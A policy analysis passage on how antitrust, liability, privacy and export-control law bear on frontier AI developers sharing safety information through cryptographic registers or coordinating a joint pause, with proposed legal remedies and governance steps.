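**Shared attacker lists** have the most legal support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then exempted exchanges of "cyber threat indicators" from antitrust law. The internet address behind an attack clearly counts as one. A list of banned accounts fits less well, because the people on it were customers and the exemption doesn't cover customer lists. Private set intersection (PSI) would help, since each company would learn only about accounts that both had banned. Each company should still decide for itself how to treat a match. If they all agreed to refuse anyone whom one of them had banned,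 a person banned by mistake would be refused by every company and might sue them for organising a boycott.

**A joint pause** is the hardest case to defend. Felstead works through four versions of it, which Alaga and Schuett had proposed in 2023:

- If each company decides on its own to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If the companies sign a contract to pause when a model fails a safety test, a court could well treat it as an agreement to restrict output, and therefore as illegal per se.
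- If each company signs separately with the same auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports that anyone's model has failed, the effect on output is similar. An independent auditor and objective tests would give the companies a better argument for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, companies that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

The secret conditional pledges described earlier would probably count as an agreement, because each company promises to stop if enough others do. A court might decline to apply the per se rule because courts have little experience with such arrangements, but few companies would want to be the test case.

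On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged pact to slow down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements and cites no internal documents. The complaint treats Amodei's September essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would reduce the value of what they pay for, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. These are only allegations, and praising an essay falls far short of signing a pact. But a pledge protocol would give plaintiffs much better evidence, because it would produce a precise record of who had agreed to stop and on what terms.

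### How a cartel could use the same tools

Companies could also use the pledge protocol to raise prices. Each would submit a pledge such as "I will charge $30 a month if three others do", and the protocol would find the largest group willing to raise prices together. Cartels often collapse because members secretly undercut one another. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) could help a cartel detect this by comparing each member's sales with its quota and announcing only whether somebody had cheated. Investigators usually look for incriminating emails, but the messages exchanged in these protocols would look like random numbers to them.

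Competitors can exchange information through an intermediary without cryptography. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, which collected figures from competing meat processors and sent the processors detailed reports. The government alleged that these exchanges harmed competition. An AI incident register would also put an intermediary between competitors, so officials would have good reason to ask what it computed.

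Developers can answer this suspicion easily, because the program doesn't need to be secret. They can publish its source code, keep a log of every question and result, and let an outside lawyer block questions about prices, customers or release dates. If the program runs in an enclave, attestation would also show that the published code was the code that ran. None of this stops the participants from making a separate deal outside the program.

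### Proposed legal remedies

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some joint research. Courts must judge the research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government before any claim can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead thinks jointly designing safety tests would probably qualify. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so he suggests amending it to allow time-limited pauses that respond to a specific danger and are open to review.

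His other legislative proposal is an exemption modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law. A draft from the Law Reform Institute, the *Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act*, would exempt exchanges of information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or reduce risks from frontier models. The cybersecurity law itself is unreliable, because Congress set it to expire on 30 September 2025, let it lapse for several weeks, and then revived it for short periods. A company that relies on the law should check that it is in force on the day of any exchange.

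Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Lawfare, March 2026) presents agency guidance as a quicker solution. From 2000 until December 2024, federal guidelines on cooperation between competitors included "safety zones" for collaborations with no more than 20% of a market, or research projects with at least three independent rivals. A project that included most frontier developers would probably have failed both tests, so new guidelines would need a separate safe harbour for AI safety. In July, aicentral reported in *The “Safety” Cartel* that the agencies had consulted on new guidelines from February to May but had not issued any.

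Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object, a procedure called a business review. Neither a favourable reply nor the guidelines would stop a private plaintiff from suing.

| Remedy | Sharing safety information | A joint pause | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing research law | Rule of reason for joint research and testing | Excluded | In force |
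| Amended research law | As now | Rule of reason, if narrow and temporary | Proposal |
| Exemption modelled on cybersecurity sharing | Exempt for listed dangers | Probably not covered | Proposed in Congress |
| New agency guidelines | Could include a safe harbour | Could explain the agencies' view, but would not bind courts | Under consideration |
| Business review | Reassurance about one plan | Possible to request, but harder to obtain | Available |

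### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that he compared this work to airlines cooperating on safety.

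Both men could be right, because they seem to have had different activities in mind. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* says that the three companies' talks appeared to concern safety cooperation in general, while Amodei also wanted the industry to coordinate its pace. Companies probably don't need a waiver to exchange attack methods, but they would take a serious risk by agreeing to a slowdown without one. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had sought a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is considerably more than a waiver for conversations.

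Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere, warned that the leading companies could use calls for stricter safety to protect their lead, because they would be setting the rules for everyone else (Infocom reports his remarks in Greek). Gomez competes with these companies, so he has an interest in the outcome, but his worry has a precedent. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an American fire-safety code. An AI developer that helped choose a safety threshold could similarly pick one that its own model had already passed. Hanley and Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calling the request for an exemption "a ruse".

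Officials have mostly been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of such requests. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Most of the specialists who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or quick replies to requests for a business review. Those measures, without an exemption, seem best for sharing information, but they leave a joint pause unprotected. A government that wants a pause could remove that problem by requiring one.

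Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. The proposal would protect exchanges of information but not an agreement to slow down. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. But a Senate vote to begin debate on the bill failed in July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, and lawmakers were still seeking changes to it in November. If Congress doesn't pass the exemption before the new session starts in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

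European law leads to similar conclusions. It prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts joint research by competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%, as long as they don't limit output or sales. Companies outside this exemption can still defend an agreement by showing that it gives consumers a fair share of the benefits, that its restrictions are indispensable and that enough competition remains. The EU's AI Act avoids part of the problem by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess risks and report serious incidents, which they can do without an agreement with one another.

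### What a court can do with the answer

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents that the other holds or controls. These can include the result of a protocol, and a company can't refuse to hand it over because it arrived in encrypted form. The random pieces of a secret sum are less useful. Someone suing all three developers could demand every piece and reconstruct A's count, but it would be simpler to demand A's incident file, which exists whether or not A takes part.

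The developers can reduce what is available by deleting the pieces after each round. They should make this a fixed routine from the start, because once a company expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence, and a court can punish it for deleting any.

An answer creates more legal risk when a company learns something new from it. Suppose B learns through PSI that someone A banned for planning a cyberattack also has an account with B. If B does nothing and that person later attacks a hospital, the match is evidence that B was warned. B's lawyers might therefore prefer not to look, but ignorance is an unreliable defence because courts also consider what a careful company would have known. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tug company liable for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few other companies had installed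 them.

Lawmakers can make it safer to receive warnings. The 2015 cybersecurity law protects companies from lawsuits over information they share under its rules, and receiving a warning under it doesn't in itself create a duty to act. Another model is American aviation, where NASA collects pilots' reports of their own mistakes and removes their names, and the regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish them. A similar law for AI would have to exclude serious cases, or companies could report a disaster to the register to gain protection from lawsuits by the victims.

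No protocol removes a duty to report to the government. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, would require developers of the most capable models to report safety incidents, including any they had also entered in an encrypted total. An earlier draft included penalties of up to $1 million a day.

The contract between the companies must also settle who pays when the system is wrong. If C enters a false record and B closes an innocent customer's account because of it, the customer will probably sue B, and B will want C to cover the cost. *AI Pacing Agreements*, from the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists directors' duties to shareholders among the risks of a slowdown. A board that accepts lower revenue should record why it thinks the company will benefit.

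### Personal data and export controls

Incident totals normally contain no personal data, but attacker lists do. European data-protection law covers email addresses and often internet addresses, and hashing them doesn't change that. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The masked entries in PSI may therefore fall outside the law while the other company holds them. The company with the original list still needs a legal basis for using it this way, and both companies hold personal data about anyone who matches. The companies will need to give people a way to challenge mistakes.

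Export controls matter when a participant, an employee or a server is foreign. Sharing a count of incidents is unlikely to be a problem, but sharing the technical details of a weapon test might be. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California can count as exporting it. Data that stay encrypted all the way to the intended recipient are often exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a secure enclave in another country, because the enclave has to decrypt the data to use them.

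The rules can also change suddenly. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. An international testing programme should plan how to continue if a participant suddenly can't take part.

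### Who hosts, pays and approves the questions

Six developers could run an MPC protocol on their own servers, but they would still need somebody to organise meetings, maintain the software and handle disputes. An industry body could do this, though outsiders may suspect it of serving its members. A government agency would have more authority, but companies may fear that anything they tell it will reach a regulator. In July 2026 the White House created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for security flaws discovered by AI, and Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would set up voluntary reporting of AI safety incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Either the clearinghouse or the reporting scheme could eventually host a register, although neither was designed to hide members' records from the host. With MPC, a government could hold one share of the data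 without being able to read the rest.

Approving the questions may take more work than computing the answers. Suppose each of six companies asks a lawyer, a security engineer and a manager to spend four hours each on every new question. Approving one question would then take 72 hours of work, while a computer would finish the sum in less than a second. With a new question every month, approvals would take 864 hours a year, or about half of one person's working time.

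The limited evidence supports this concern. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who worked on OpenMined's software, draws on interviews and workshops between 2021 and 2023 with AI companies, researchers and campaign groups. It found that collaborations struggled even when the enclaves worked, because people had trouble managing the burden of governance, enforcing policies and understanding the security guarantees. The study gives no figures, but its findings are consistent with the 2024 rehearsal, in which the human steps took nearly all of the time. The designer's prototypes included a screen where participants could discuss and vote on each calculation, and a plain view of its progress for people who don't read code.

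Giving every company a veto protects secrets but blocks many questions. If each of six companies independently approves 90% of proposals, all six will approve only 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If four votes out of six are enough, about 98% will pass, but a majority could approve a question that harms only one company. The companies could agree unanimously on a few questions to repeat every quarter, and keep the veto for new ones. Those approvals would need an expiry date, since a harmless question can become revealing when a member leaves.

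Projects can also fail because their supporters leave. In 2022 Twitter's machine-learning ethics team announced that it would work with OpenMined to let outsiders study Twitter's systems privately. Elon Musk bought the company that autumn and laid off most of the team. OpenMined still listed X, as Twitter had become, among its partners in its *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), but acknowledged that the technology was "not yet widely deployed". Other projects end because members lose interest in the extra privacy, as happened in the Estonian trade association. A contract with a fixed term and a budget could at least protect a project from a change of management.

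### Why some companies stay out

A company that cares only about money will join if

v > c + x

where v is the value of the answers to it, c is its share of the cost, and x is the expected loss from exposing its own secrets or faults. Suppose a register costs $3 million a year and six developers share this equally, so c is $0.5 million. If the answers are worth $2 million to each of them and the expected loss from exposure is $1 million, joining is worth $0.5 million a year.

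The developer with the most to hide has a larger x. If it has covered up a serious failure and expects to lose $5 million by taking part, it will stay out. The leading developer may have a smaller v, because it has already met problems that its rivals are only beginning to see, and any lesson it shares helps them catch up. Each departure also makes the register less useful and more expensive for the remaining members. With four members, c rises to $0.75 million and it becomes easier to work out each member's contribution from the total.

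In theory, customers could put pressure on companies that stay out by assuming the worst about them. This works only if joining is normal and customers see no innocent reason for a company to refuse. When only two companies have joined, a third can plausibly say it is waiting for legal advice.

Governments can influence the decision to join most directly by making participation compulsory, which would bring in the companies with the most to hide. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this, since it would also require review by independent organisations. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing.

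Large customers could require their suppliers to join a register without waiting for a general law. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* describes a proposal that would require AI suppliers with at least $100 million in Pentagon contracts to report acute national security risks within 72 hours and confirm their security information every 90 days. The Pentagon could also require suppliers to join a register as a condition of its contracts. A company with a $200 million contract would then have a strong reason to join, even at an expected loss of $5 million.

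Insurers could make a similar offer. If a developer pays $10 million a year for cover, a 10% discount for joining would save it $1 million, twice its $0.5 million share of the cost. An insurer could also encourage honest inputs by requiring the developer to enter the same figures in the register and in its insurance application. If the developer lied in both, its policy might be void when it needed to claim.

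### Who chooses the questions

OpenMined's *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* argues that with privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), a company negotiating with a researcher no longer has to decide whether to trust them with its data, and can instead ask, "Should this question be answered?"

One objection to controlled access is that the company still decides which questions get answered. It can approve a question about its average failure rate and reject one about its worst failure, then advertise that it has opened its systems to independent study. Controlled access also suits researchers who already know what to look for. Someone who can read a company's files may notice that it never ran an important test, but someone limited to approved calculations would have to suspect this first. Companies might even cite a private system as a reason to refuse more open access.

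OpenMined replies that the alternative is usually no access at all. In 2023 it told the Senate that direct access to leading AI systems was "virtually impossible" for people the developers didn't pay. A narrow answer is better than none, and companies may accept harder questions once they see that earlier ones caused no leaks.

This is a good reason to offer controlled access, but not to let companies control it alone. An independent panel could approve the questions, and the company could object only if a particular answer would reveal a secret. The panel could publish every refusal with a reason, and treat a company's silence after 30 days as consent. Under a similar arrangement in European law, a national regulator already decides which researchers can have data from large online platforms, and the platforms can ask for changes only on limited grounds. Courts, inspectors and whistleblowers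 would still need to see original documents, because they often find problems that nobody had thought to ask about.

### The order in which to settle these matters

1. **Decide whether the arrangement shares facts or limits what companies do.** If it limits output or release dates, the companies should seek a legal requirement or an exemption before they exchange any pledges. A better protocol won't help them.
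2. **Write down the exact question and the form of the answer.** Antitrust lawyers can then assess a specific plan, and the companies can submit it for a business review. Lawyers should also check it for personal data and controlled technology at this point, while changing it is still cheap.
3. **Agree on what happens after each answer.** The contract should state who must act on a warning, what records everyone keeps and for how long, and who pays for mistakes.
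4. **Choose the host and the rules for new questions.** The companies should do this before they know which questions will embarrass them.
5. **Find enough members and money for a fixed term.** If a necessary company refuses to join, the others can approach its regulators, insurers or large customers before they spend money on software.
6. **Choose the technology and rehearse with invented data.** The rehearsal should include the lawyers and managers who will approve real questions.
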